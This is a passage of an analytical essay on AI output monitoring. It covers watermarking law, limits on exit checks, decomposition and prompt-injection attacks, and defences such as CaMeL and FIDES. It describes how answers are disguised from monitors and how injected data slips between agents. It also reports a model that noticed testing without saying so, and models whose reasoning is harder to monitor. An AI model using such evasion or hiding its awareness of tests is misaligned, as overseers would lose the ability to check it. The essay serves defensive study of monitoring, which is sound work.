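The EU's AI Act sets out the duty to mark AI outputs in general terms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed the duty's August start. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported the end of the grace period for older systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

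The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary code written by independent experts. Companies that sign it must generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique is good enough yet. The code lists printing and scanning, playing and recording audio, and filming a screen among the ordinary operations that marks should survive, "to the extent technically feasible".

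That qualification is important given the results for audio. The code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies may rely on their own tests until accepted benchmarks exist. Its drafters considered detectors that work without a mark, such as those in RRDataset, too immature to meet the law's standards, so the code makes them optional.

Under the code, a watermark alone is enough for ordinary text, because plain text can't hold metadata. A text watermark usually lies in the choice of words, so it can survive printing and OCR, but it works only in long passages. The code calls for watermarks in passages of more than 200 tokens and exempts very short text, which would surely include the parcel notice.

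California's AI disclosure law doesn't cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the duties that began in August, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains how a new act, SB 1000, changed them eight weeks later. The hidden mark the law requires must now be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. It is unclear whether a mark that disappears when someone photographs a screen meets this standard. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.

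The duties for platforms come from an earlier act. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), platforms must let users view or download standard origin data instead of removing it. All eight platforms failed to do this for the Post. The rule applies to social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. In the EU, the code only encourages companies that run platforms to preserve the metadata.

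The California rule would probably change nothing in the case of the crushed parcel, because the record disappeared when the customer photographed the laptop, before any platform received the file.

### What a missing mark can prove

Suppose the courier's fraud team receives 1,000 pictures, 500 of them AI-made. If 80% of the AI pictures came from systems that add a watermark, and 70% of those watermarks survive, the team's detector finds 280 marks. Of the 720 pictures without a mark, 220 are AI-made. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to about 31%, which is useful but far from proof that the picture is real.

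People who want to deceive the courier are also likely to choose a system that doesn't add marks. If only 20% of the AI pictures came from systems that add them, the detector would find 70 marks, and 430 of the 930 unmarked pictures, or 46%, would be AI-made. A missing mark would then be almost worthless as evidence that a picture isn't AI-made, even though the watermark worked as well as before. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

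Systems that don't mark their output are easy to find. In the Post's test, even the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a Content Credentials record. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computer, and often switch off a marking step that runs after the picture is finished. The EU code encourages developers to build the watermark into the model itself, where it should be harder to remove. California's rule for download sites (Mayer Brown, 2025) may make unmarked models less convenient to find, but it applies only to sites that knowingly offer them, and it doesn't remove copies that people already have.

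Finding a mark is much better evidence, if the detector's false alarm rate is low and the look-up confirms the match. The courier could then reasonably refuse a refund, or at least ask for the parcel back.

Most genuine photographs have no signed record, so it would be a mistake to treat every unmarked picture as suspect. Yet many people already lean towards suspicion. Li and colleagues asked participants what they assume when they can't decide whether a picture is real. Of those who had judged everyday scenes, 70% chose AI, as did 89% of those who had judged pictures of wars, disasters and similar subjects.

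## Can a check at the model's exit be enough?

Most of the gaps described so far can be fixed individually. A mail filter can decode QR codes, an image monitor can read captions, and a chat window can wait for the result of a safety check before loading a picture. An AI company could build many such fixes into its exit check, but even a good exit check may not make later checks unnecessary.

There is a general argument that it wouldn't:

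1. An exit check judges content in one form, on an assumption about how the receiver will interpret it.
2. The receiver may interpret it differently.
3. The monitor neither knows nor controls the receiver.
4. So no exit check can guarantee that an output will do no harm.

The argument is only about guarantees, so it would still hold if an exit check stopped 99% of scams, a rate most people would be happy with.

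The first premise is hard to dispute. The word "Gift" on a label means "present" in English and "poison" in German, so a monitor can't judge even a one-word output without assuming a language. The other two premises are true only in some situations.

### When the monitor and the receiver disagree

Network security had this problem long before language models. Many companies use software that monitors their network traffic for signs of an attack. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* argued that the traffic doesn't contain enough information to show what will happen on the machine that receives it. The machine may discard data that the monitor accepted, or accept data that the monitor discarded, and so act on a different message from the one the monitor checked. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular monitoring products, and all four were vulnerable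 to every attack they tried.

The attacks on those 1998 products did not involve AI, but EchoLeak exploited the same kind of mismatch, in this case between Copilot's link filter and its display. An exit check has one advantage over the 1998 products, which is that it can hold back an answer until the check is complete. The older products only monitored traffic, so it kept flowing if they crashed.

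The most natural reply to the second premise is that a capable monitor can read nearly anything a person can. A multimodal model can interpret captions, drawings and Thai text, so fewer forms remain in which a person would understand something the monitor missed.

A check that reads the request and the answer together, like Anthropic's, can also use the request to judge how the receiver is likely to interpret the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on that system, compares such a check with an older pair that read requests and answers separately. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the combined check, and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older pair. That is about half the rate, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally good, testers would still find two or fewer weaknesses in the combined check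 about one time in five by chance. Testers also took longer to find attacks on the combined check that worked on every test question. They found only one, after 100 hours, compared with four on the older pair, after 27 hours on average.

Disguising an answer from the monitor also tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two known attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The researchers worry about the gap between those two results because somebody may find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

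Developers can also give the receiver fewer ways to interpret an answer. An app that shows plain text, without images or clickable links, gives a browser much less to act on. At the extreme, a bank could limit its chatbot to 500 approved replies and test each one in its own app. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, discuss a similar scheme and concede that it would greatly limit the model's usefulness. The scheme also works only while the answer stays in the app. A customer can paste a reply into an email, and the bank hasn't tested what the email program will do with it.

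### The confinement problem

The third premise, about not controlling the receiver, resembles a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagines a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, such as a service for calculating taxes, and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner.

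The program might leak data by saving it in a file that its owner opens later, or by sending the owner a message. Leaks through the bill are harder to prevent, because the owner must receive a copy and the program could choose the details on it to convey information. Lampson estimates that even a sufficiently restricted bill would let through a few bits, or tens of bits.

Total isolation would stop a program from leaking information, but "A Note on the Confinement Problem" calls it "quite impractical", since even an ordinary request to the operating system can reveal something. The paper instead proposes letting the customer determine what goes into each channel that could leak. With a purchase order, for example, the customer works out the price from a published list. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can take the less demanding option of limiting how much information the channel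 can carry.

The company can't withhold a language model's answers without making the service useless, and a 500-word answer can carry thousands of bits of information. Limiting the model to 500 approved replies would cut that to about nine bits per reply.

Lampson also had a considerable advantage over the designer of an exit check, because in his problem a trusted supervisor program controls the computer on which everything runs. One of his rules is that any program the customer doesn't trust must be confined if a confined program calls it. Applied to AI output, the rule would cover every browser, messaging service and printer that handles the answer. An AI company can supervise its own apps, but it can't supervise a tenant who photographs a notice in the hallway.

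Sometimes, though, the company runs the receiver, and then the third premise is false. Suppose an AI agent makes bank transfers through the company's own software and must never pay an account outside an approved list. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a monitor can enforce such a rule without any errors if it observes every action and can stop each one. The monitor only has to compare the next payment with the list, without interpreting the agent's text or predicting its plans. The proof doesn't cover actions on somebody else's machine, such as a messaging service fetching a link preview.

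### What the theorems prove

Several theorems about AI filtering depend on assumptions that fit some outputs much better than others, so they do not prove the whole argument.

Glukhov and colleagues study monitors that check an output's meaning rather than its wording. Their first result is that no such monitor can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, which follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Suppose a program runs a long mathematical search and deletes the user's files only if the search succeeds. To classify the program, a monitor has to determine whether the search will ever succeed, and no method can do that for every possible search. A monitor can still classify many programs correctly.

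Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real computers have limited memory and real models have limited output. Amer and colleagues explain that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect monitor exists only when some algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the rule. Without such an algorithm, every monitor makes infinitely many mistakes, and a monitor that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. But if outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect monitor could in principle be an enormous list of verdicts, although the theorem doesn't provide a way to compile it.

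Infinitely many mistakes may also matter less if they are all in texts that nobody will ever ask for, which is possible. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some monitor blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones no more often than that rate. Again, no single procedure finds these monitors for every rule.

The second result from Glukhov and colleagues does apply to outputs of limited length, and of these theorems it is the closest to the argument about receivers. Suppose the receiver may have a rule that turns harmless-looking text back into harmful text, the monitor doesn't have it, and the model can follow any such rule it is given. Then any text could stand for a harmful one. A monitor that has to catch everything harmful the receiver could recover must therefore block every output, and the only other consistent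 policy is to block none.

This argument is valid, but it assumes that the model can follow any rule perfectly, and the drop in Claude's science scores suggests that real models don't. It also assumes that the monitor sees only the output. If the user has to explain the rule to the model, a monitor that also reads the request can find the explanation there. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover monitors that check requests and answers together.

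Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a monitor that could classify outputs correctly if it had more time. They prove that for any harmless model, there is a second model, about equally fast, and a measure of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient monitor can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it runs for longer than the models do.

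The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve, however many computers work on them at once. The harm in the theorem becomes apparent only to someone who does all that computing, which is more than the monitor can do. Cryptographers assume such puzzles exist but haven't proved it. A quantum computer could break the original kind, but newer kinds depend on a different problem that may resist quantum computers. If somebody found a fast way to solve every kind, the proof would no longer work.

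The theorem also applies only when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. They call the model in their companion theorem about prompts contrived, and the output theorem uses the same technique. Their example of a realistic case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients. A monitor might have to work through the plan's consequences to notice the harm. To recognise the harm in the parcel notice, it would only need to know that the sender isn't a courier.

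In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the same work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) also tested two real filters on jailbreaks. Llama Guard passed 59% to 67% of the answers that reached it, depending on the model, and ShieldGemma passed 83% to 90%. These results are poor, but they count every answer that passed, harmful or not, and both filters are small. This part of the test didn't hide harmful content behind a time-lock puzzle, so the results are better evidence about the two filters than about the theorem.

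*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) reports a broader test on a range of models, using prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computing power, but it levelled off above zero every time. One would also expect this result from ordinary classifiers with blind spots.

A company can't learn from this argument how often its exit check will fail in normal use. This is an objection to the importance of the conclusion, not to any of the three premises. People rarely have guarantees about anything, and a low error rate may be enough.

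Whether a check at the model's exit is enough depends on who causes the errors and how much loss they cause. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss per use, which is the share of uses that come from an attacker, times the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the monitor, times the smallest loss that follows. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds one time in 100, then ten million uses produce ten successes. If each success costs a victim £2, the total is £20, and the lack of a guarantee is not a serious concern. If each costs £50,000, the total is £500,000, even though the monitor was right in almost every use.

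### The endpoint argument

Designers of computer networks faced a similar question about where to put checks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses how to copy a file from one computer to another without damage. The network can check every piece of data in transit, but a disk may misread the file before the network receives it, or a program may garble it after it arrives. It is much safer for the receiving computer to read the finished copy back from its own disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and compare it with the checksum of the original.

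"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data on each leg of its journey. Programmers assumed that these checks made file transfers reliable, but no check ran while a gateway computer copied data internally. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printouts.

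As a general principle, some functions can be carried out completely only with the help of the application at the end of the path. This seems to count against relying on exit checks, since what an output has become can be seen only at the end of the path.

However, Saltzer and colleagues don't recommend removing the earlier checks. If a network loses one message in 100, a file that needs 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and the two computers waste a lot of effort on retries. Reducing the loss to one in 10,000 raises the 37% to 99%. The early check doesn't have to be perfect, because the final one catches what remains. Similarly, an exit check that stopped 90 of 100 scams would leave ten for the warning feature on the recipient's phone. We can therefore accept the argument's premises and conclusion without treating them as a reason to do without exit checks.

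The comparison with file transfer has two weaknesses. A computer can resend a damaged file, but nobody can take back a threat or a hospital appointment once it has been sent. Also, both computers are programmed to get the file through intact, whereas the person who receives an AI output may not want it checked. A pensioner who receives the parcel notice would welcome a warning, but a user who asked the model for something dangerous would switch it off, so the exit check may be the last one outside that user's control.

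Saltzer and colleagues treat controlling misbehaving users as a separate requirement. They suggest that a network might automatically encrypt all its traffic to stop users or programs from deliberately exposing information, even if honest applications already encrypt their own messages. Neither kind of encryption can replace the other. By the same reasoning, a check on the recipient's phone can protect the recipient from a scam, but restraining a malicious user is largely the AI company's job.

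### Harmless until someone posts it

The sentence "She finishes at half past five and walks home through the park" helps somebody decide when to start dinner if it is posted in a family's group chat, but if it is posted in a forum whose members have been harassing the woman, it helps them find her.

The sentence is already in plain text and the exit check can understand every word, so neither a better reader nor a switch to plain text would help here. The receiver doesn't decode anything that the monitor missed. The second premise is true only in the loose sense that the forum's members will use the sentence differently than the family would.

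The request might reveal the purpose if the user mentions the forum. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that a category such as violence or self-harm includes both harmful and legitimate uses, and it describes a guard whose rules specify which contexts to allow as well as which behaviour to block. But the guard can only use context that exists when it runs. If the user asks for help with the grammar and decides an hour later where to post the sentence, the exit check has no evidence of the purpose, and it would be absurd to block every sentence about when people walk home.

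The forum's operator is in a much better position because it can see the rest of the thread and the account's history. But a moderator who doesn't know the woman may see only a dull remark about a park. She may be the only person who recognises the danger, so a report button could be more useful than any classifier. In this case, the argument against relying on exit checks seems right.

### Harmful only when combined

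Harmful content can also be split between two answers that are each harmless on their own. The exit check correctly passes both, and the harm appears when somebody combines them.

This is less of a threat when the user doesn't already know what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues note that the user needs to know how the parts fit together, and someone who knows that may learn little from the parts. It is also manageable when all the requests come from one account, because a monitor that keeps a history can check the answers together.

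Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied requests from accounts that the AI company can't link to one another. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of software. They may belong to three programmers with unrelated projects, or to one person who will combine the pieces on a computer at home. The company can receive exactly the same requests either way, so it can't tell the two cases apart by reading them. The researchers tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits.

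*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes something close to Lampson's less demanding option, a limit on how much forbidden information can leak across all the answers a user receives. The method adds randomness to the model's responses, and a stricter limit makes them less useful. It presumably also requires knowing which answers went to the same person.

A downstream check does better than one at the model's exit only if it receives the combined pieces. A DNA company that receives a finished design can screen the whole sequence, even if its parts came from a dozen separate conversations. If someone combines the answers privately, no later check runs, and the AI company is the only party that handled all of them. Moving the check to the end of the path would help the woman in the park but make this case worse.

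Most of the remedies that Sun and colleagues suggest address the third premise. A company could link accounts to real identities more reliably, make new accounts harder to get, or keep control over how people use the answers, for example by running generated code only on its own machines. They acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. This would affect someone who wants to ask a chatbot about a drinking problem without giving a name.

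## How a monitor can take the later path into account

An AI company can find out where its outputs usually go next and plan its checks around that, although an exit check can't guarantee that an output will do no harm. Counting the harmful outputs the checks miss on each route shows where another check would help most.

### Which misses reach someone

Suppose people use a model to write 10,000 scam messages, and the exit check catches 90% of them. Of the 1,000 it misses, 900 travel as text, and a later check, such as an email service's fraud filter, catches 90% of those. The other 100 travel as pictures, which no later check can read.

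| | Text | Pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams that get past the exit check | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Scams that reach someone | 90 | 100 | 190 |

Overall, 1.9% of the scams get through. Pictures make up a tenth of the scams the exit check misses, but more than half of those that get through. Multiplying the two 10% miss rates would have given 1%, which is too low.

Even the 1.9% figure holds only if scammers don't choose a channel based on the checks. If they switch entirely to pictures, all 1,000 missed messages arrive, or 10% of the original messages.

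Suppose the company can add one more check. A second copy of the exit classifier would help very little, because it normally gives the same text the same score and so misses the same 1,000 messages. If small random differences let it catch 2% of them, the number arriving would fall from 190 to about 186. A picture check that catches only half of the picture scams would reduce the number from 190 to 140 and halve the worst case, from 10% to 5%.

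The later text check is useful here only because it catches scams that the exit check misses. It might do that by using different evidence, such as the sender's history or complaints from other recipients. If the email service ran the same classifier as the AI company, all 1,000 scams would arrive, even though both companies could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate. OpenAI's two checks on generated images complemented each other well, probably because one examined the request and the other the finished picture.

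### Decoding what the receiver will decode

The most direct way to extend a monitor's coverage is to convert each output into every form a likely receiver could extract from it, then check each result. The monitor can run OCR on a picture, decode any QR codes in it and transcribe a recording. It may have to repeat the process, since a PDF can contain a scanned page with a QR code on it. Designers need to limit the number of layers the monitor opens and decide whether to block, hold or release anything still unopened at that limit.

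The benefit depends on how accurately the monitor can decode each form. QR codes usually decode exactly, but converting drawn words and speech back to text introduces more errors.

The monitor's decoder can also be weaker than the receiver's, as with the mail filters that can't read a decorated QR code. One solution is to release a new version made from what the monitor decoded. For a QR code, the monitor would read the address, check it and draw a new, plain code. The recipient's phone would then open the address that the monitor had checked. The monitor would block any code it couldn't read, including the occasional legitimate one.

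Rebuilding works less well for other media. A monitor could have a standard voice read the approved transcript of a recording, which would be fine for a train announcement but ruin a song.

Extra decoders also take time and raise more false alarms. If a harmless file goes through six checks, each with an independent false alarm rate of 0.5%, it has about a 3% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The monitor can limit both problems by running only the checks that suit the file and its destination.

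### Checking the words before rendering them

Words are usually easier to check before software turns them into a picture or speech. OpenAI's prompt check does this for images, but it can't cover wording that the model adds later. A developer could have the model put a poster's exact wording in a separate text field, then check that field before the generator draws the poster.

The generator might still draw something other than the approved text, so the finished picture needs a check too. Part of that check could be to compare the words in the picture with the approved text. If the approved text says "Collect your parcel by Friday" and OCR finds "Pay the £2 release fee" in the picture, software can detect the difference without judging whether either sentence is harmful. The comparison would have to tolerate small spelling errors, or many posters might fail.

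This method adds little work in voice systems that already write a script, but it doesn't suit a model that generates sound directly. It also misses text in images that users upload.

### Limiting what an output can do

Some protections don't require a monitor to recognise harmful content. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can give away. If the limit is £20 per conversation, a thousand successful deceptions could still cost £20,000, so the company also needs a daily limit.

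OpenAI analyses such risks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Maria's assistant has to read her email, which makes that source hard to remove. Turning off link previews removes one sink, and OpenAI's public-address rule restricts another.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *AutoDojo* that limits on actions can hold up better than text filters. They tested ten defences against prompt injections that a program kept revising based on which ones succeeded. On an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all of the standard attacks but let 28.0% of the revised ones succeed. Progent, which restricts an agent to actions derived from the user's request, let 7.7% succeed. With no defence, the rate was 52.4%.

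PIGuard also removed harmless material that agents needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed by a quarter to a half. Progent reduced that share by at most seven percentage points.

How specific the user's request is also matters. "Change my address to 12 Mill Lane" specifies the action and its details, while "Do everything on the list at this web page" lets the page's author decide what happens. PIGuard let 17.3% of the revised attacks succeed on fully specified requests and 54.2% on the most open ones. With Progent, the rate was at most 11% for every type of request. However, Ma and colleagues explain that Progent often grants only read permission when a request is very open. This stops an attacker's payment, but it would also stop one the user wanted.

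*AgentDyn* (2026) reports a similar problem on more open-ended tasks, where most of the defences tested with GPT-4o blocked too much. Limits are easiest to set when a developer knows in advance what the agent needs to do and which channel it will use.

### How CaMeL uses labels

A developer can also label private or untrusted data and check the label whenever the data is about to leave the system. The label records where the data came from and who may read it, so the check doesn't depend on interpreting the content. If Maria's assistant turned her hospital appointment into a picture or a QR code, the new file could carry the same label.

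CaMeL is a well-known design of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits it to Google DeepMind and describes it as a break from two and a half years of very little progress. Suppose Maria asks a CaMeL assistant to send her sister a summary of today's email:

1. A planning model receives Maria's request and a list of available tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has another model summarise them and sends the result to her sister.
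2. An interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the messages and labels them with their origin and permitted readers.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter gives the summary the labels of the messages behind it.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy. If the sister isn't a permitted reader of the hospital's message, the interpreter can block the action or, as TechSpot describes, ask the user to confirm it.

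Hidden instructions in the email could still produce a bad summary, but they can't add a recipient or a new step, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the email.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that CaMeL changes an agent's design rather than its monitoring. The developer has to design the app around CaMeL, so an AI company can't simply add it to a customer's finished app as it could an output classifier.

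### How FIDES uses labels

FIDES, a Microsoft design, keeps more of an ordinary agent's step-by-step planning. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When a system combines data, it also combines the labels. A summary of two messages is untrusted if either message is. If Maria and her hospital may read the first message, and Maria and a courier may read the second, only Maria may read the summary.

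When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The planning model receives the variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data inside.

When the planner needs to know something about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, it can have an isolated model answer with only "yes" or "no". An attacker who controls the email can then influence the plan by at most one bit. If the answer is yes, the isolated model can extract the date and names into another container, which the calendar tool opens.

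FIDES checks each tool call before carrying it out. One policy allows important actions only if untrusted data hasn't influenced them. Another allows the agent to send data only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. A developer can relax the first policy for a narrow answer like "yes", or allow a trusted recipient to receive untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. The advantage of FIDES was that it completed more ordinary tasks while the checks were on:

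| Tasks completed, using GPT-4o | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding the checks to the basic agent lowers the simple average across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raises it to 50%. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks doubles to about 16 percentage points.

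The perfect security result is less impressive than it looks. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. In a real office, someone has to assign the labels without knowing where an attack will appear. The tests also left out the restricted "yes" or "no" answers, because most of the tasks didn't need them.

### Later tests of CaMeL

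Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its original result on AgentDojo as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the rival completed 59.

The makers of a rival to CaMeL ran this comparison, so they have an interest in the result, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. CaMeL's planner writes its program before any data arrives, so it has to know in advance what each tool will return. Missing documentation might therefore also explain some differences between tests. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL reduced ordinary task completion. It was the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of task completion on four of five models.

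The labels can also disappear when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second summarised the results and the third sent messages. The second agent put the summary into its written request to the third, which treated the entire request as trusted instructions. Text that an outsider had planted in the database could then change what the third agent did, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

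The remedy was to send instructions and data separately, as a parameterised query does for a database, and to keep the labels attached to the data. Five models were tested with 949 attacks each. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, 0.2% succeeded, all involving data that had lost its untrusted status between agents. When labels passed from agent to agent, no attacks succeeded.

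Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, the attacks worked only 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks tailored to GPT-5.5 might still succeed. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by an average of 13.4 percentage points for those two stronger models and 21.6 points across all five. Passing labels between agents lowered it by another 0.85 points for the stronger two and 3.2 points across all five.

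Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner must prepare for pop-ups, loading pages and failed clicks that it can't observe. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a plan with many branches to cover these events. Their design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Misleading content on the screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, and cross-checking with a second model didn't rule this out.

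### Where the labels stop helping

Labels work best for direct copying. If an assistant copies Maria's appointment into a message, the message gets the appointment's label. But labels may not catch the small leak that remains under OpenAI's public-address rule, where an agent's choice of web page reveals something private.

FIDES doesn't track such indirect flows. Costa and colleagues argue that doing so would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read something private could do almost nothing visible to outsiders. CaMeL tracks them in its strict mode. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, and 23.1% got past CaMeL's normal mode, compared with none in strict mode.

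The final reply to the user may also go unchecked. FIDES normally checks only tool calls, on the assumption that the reply is harmless, although a developer can extend the check to replies. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final reply either. In Maria's case, the leak came from a preview of the reply.

To prevent that, the developer has to treat the reply as a message to everyone who may receive part of it. When link previews are on, those recipients include the owner of any linked site. A policy that lists only Maria as the reader would approve the reply, even if all the labels were correct.

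The right people also have to maintain the labels. A hospital email might list its sender and recipient as permitted readers, but Maria may want her husband to read it too. Every exception needs a rule or a confirmation, and Tallam and Miller, like OpenAI, worry that people will click through too many confirmations. The second model also adds delay, especially when it has to read many emails one by one.

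None of this would stop the parcel notice, because a scammer can ask for it openly and it contains no private data. Labels help protect an honest user from leaks and prompt injection, but a company still needs other checks for users who want to cause harm.

### Relying on a signature or on the receiver

A system can also judge a file by its producer. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes letting an AI agent's outgoing pictures and sound pass unaltered only if a trusted producer, such as a speech program, has signed them. The system then doesn't have to guess whether an unfamiliar file is genuine, but the method fails if someone takes over the producer or steals its signing key.

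A valid signature is also weak evidence that the content is harmless. A trusted speech program could sign a recording of the parcel notice, just as a C2PA record can accurately describe the origin of a misleading picture. The method is easiest to use inside one company, where the list of producers is short. On the open internet, it would hold up harmless files from everyone who isn't on the list.

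The remaining option is to decide at the receiving end, where the output is in its final form. A phone can check the address in a QR code just before opening it, and a DNA company can screen the finished sequence. Some receivers can also establish facts that an exit check cannot. For example, a passkey's proximity check shows that two devices are close together.

An exit check can make this easier by passing on its results. For example, an AI company could tell an app that it checked the words in a picture but not the QR code in the corner. The app could then run a QR decoder instead of repeating the word check. The message must distinguish "checked and found nothing" from "not checked", which a score of 0 in OpenAI's moderation tool does not do.

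Receivers can't be the only protection, though, because they do little to restrain a malicious user.

### Monitoring the model's internal activity

A monitor can also examine a language model's activations while the model produces an output. Activations are long lists of numbers that represent the material the model is processing. Researchers can train a small classifier to recognise patterns in these numbers, or try to translate them into ordinary language.

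In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to do the translation. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve useful information. But training doesn't directly reward truthful or readable explanations, so the researchers compared their findings with results from other methods.

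Anthropic used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, so a monitor that read only the output would have missed them.

Reading a model's outputs may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

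Some internal signals require no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons (single units inside a model) to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An internal monitor might detect a scam whether the model was about to write it, draw it or say it aloud, because the monitor doesn't have to decode the finished file. But it may not work equally well for every form. The experiments on modal aphasia suggest that a pattern learned from text might not appear when the same model makes a picture.

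Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques.

Even a monitor that read the model's activations perfectly would have nothing more to read once the model finished, so it couldn't show that a user would later post a harmless sentence in a hostile forum, or that a messaging app would open a link. App makers usually can't run such a monitor on a commercial model either, because they receive the answer without the activations.

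### False alarms when harm is rare

Adding checks to every route can produce too many false alarms to handle. Suppose a company sends out ten million answers a day, 1,000 of them harmful. If an exit check catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, the false-alarm rate Anthropic achieved, it produces 900 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones a day.

The company then adds four more checks, each with the same false alarm rate, and together they catch half of the remaining 100 harmful answers. If the checks make independent errors and all run on every answer, they add nearly 20,000 false alarms to catch 50 more harmful answers. That might be worthwhile if each missed harmful answer could kill someone, but not if each could cost someone £2.

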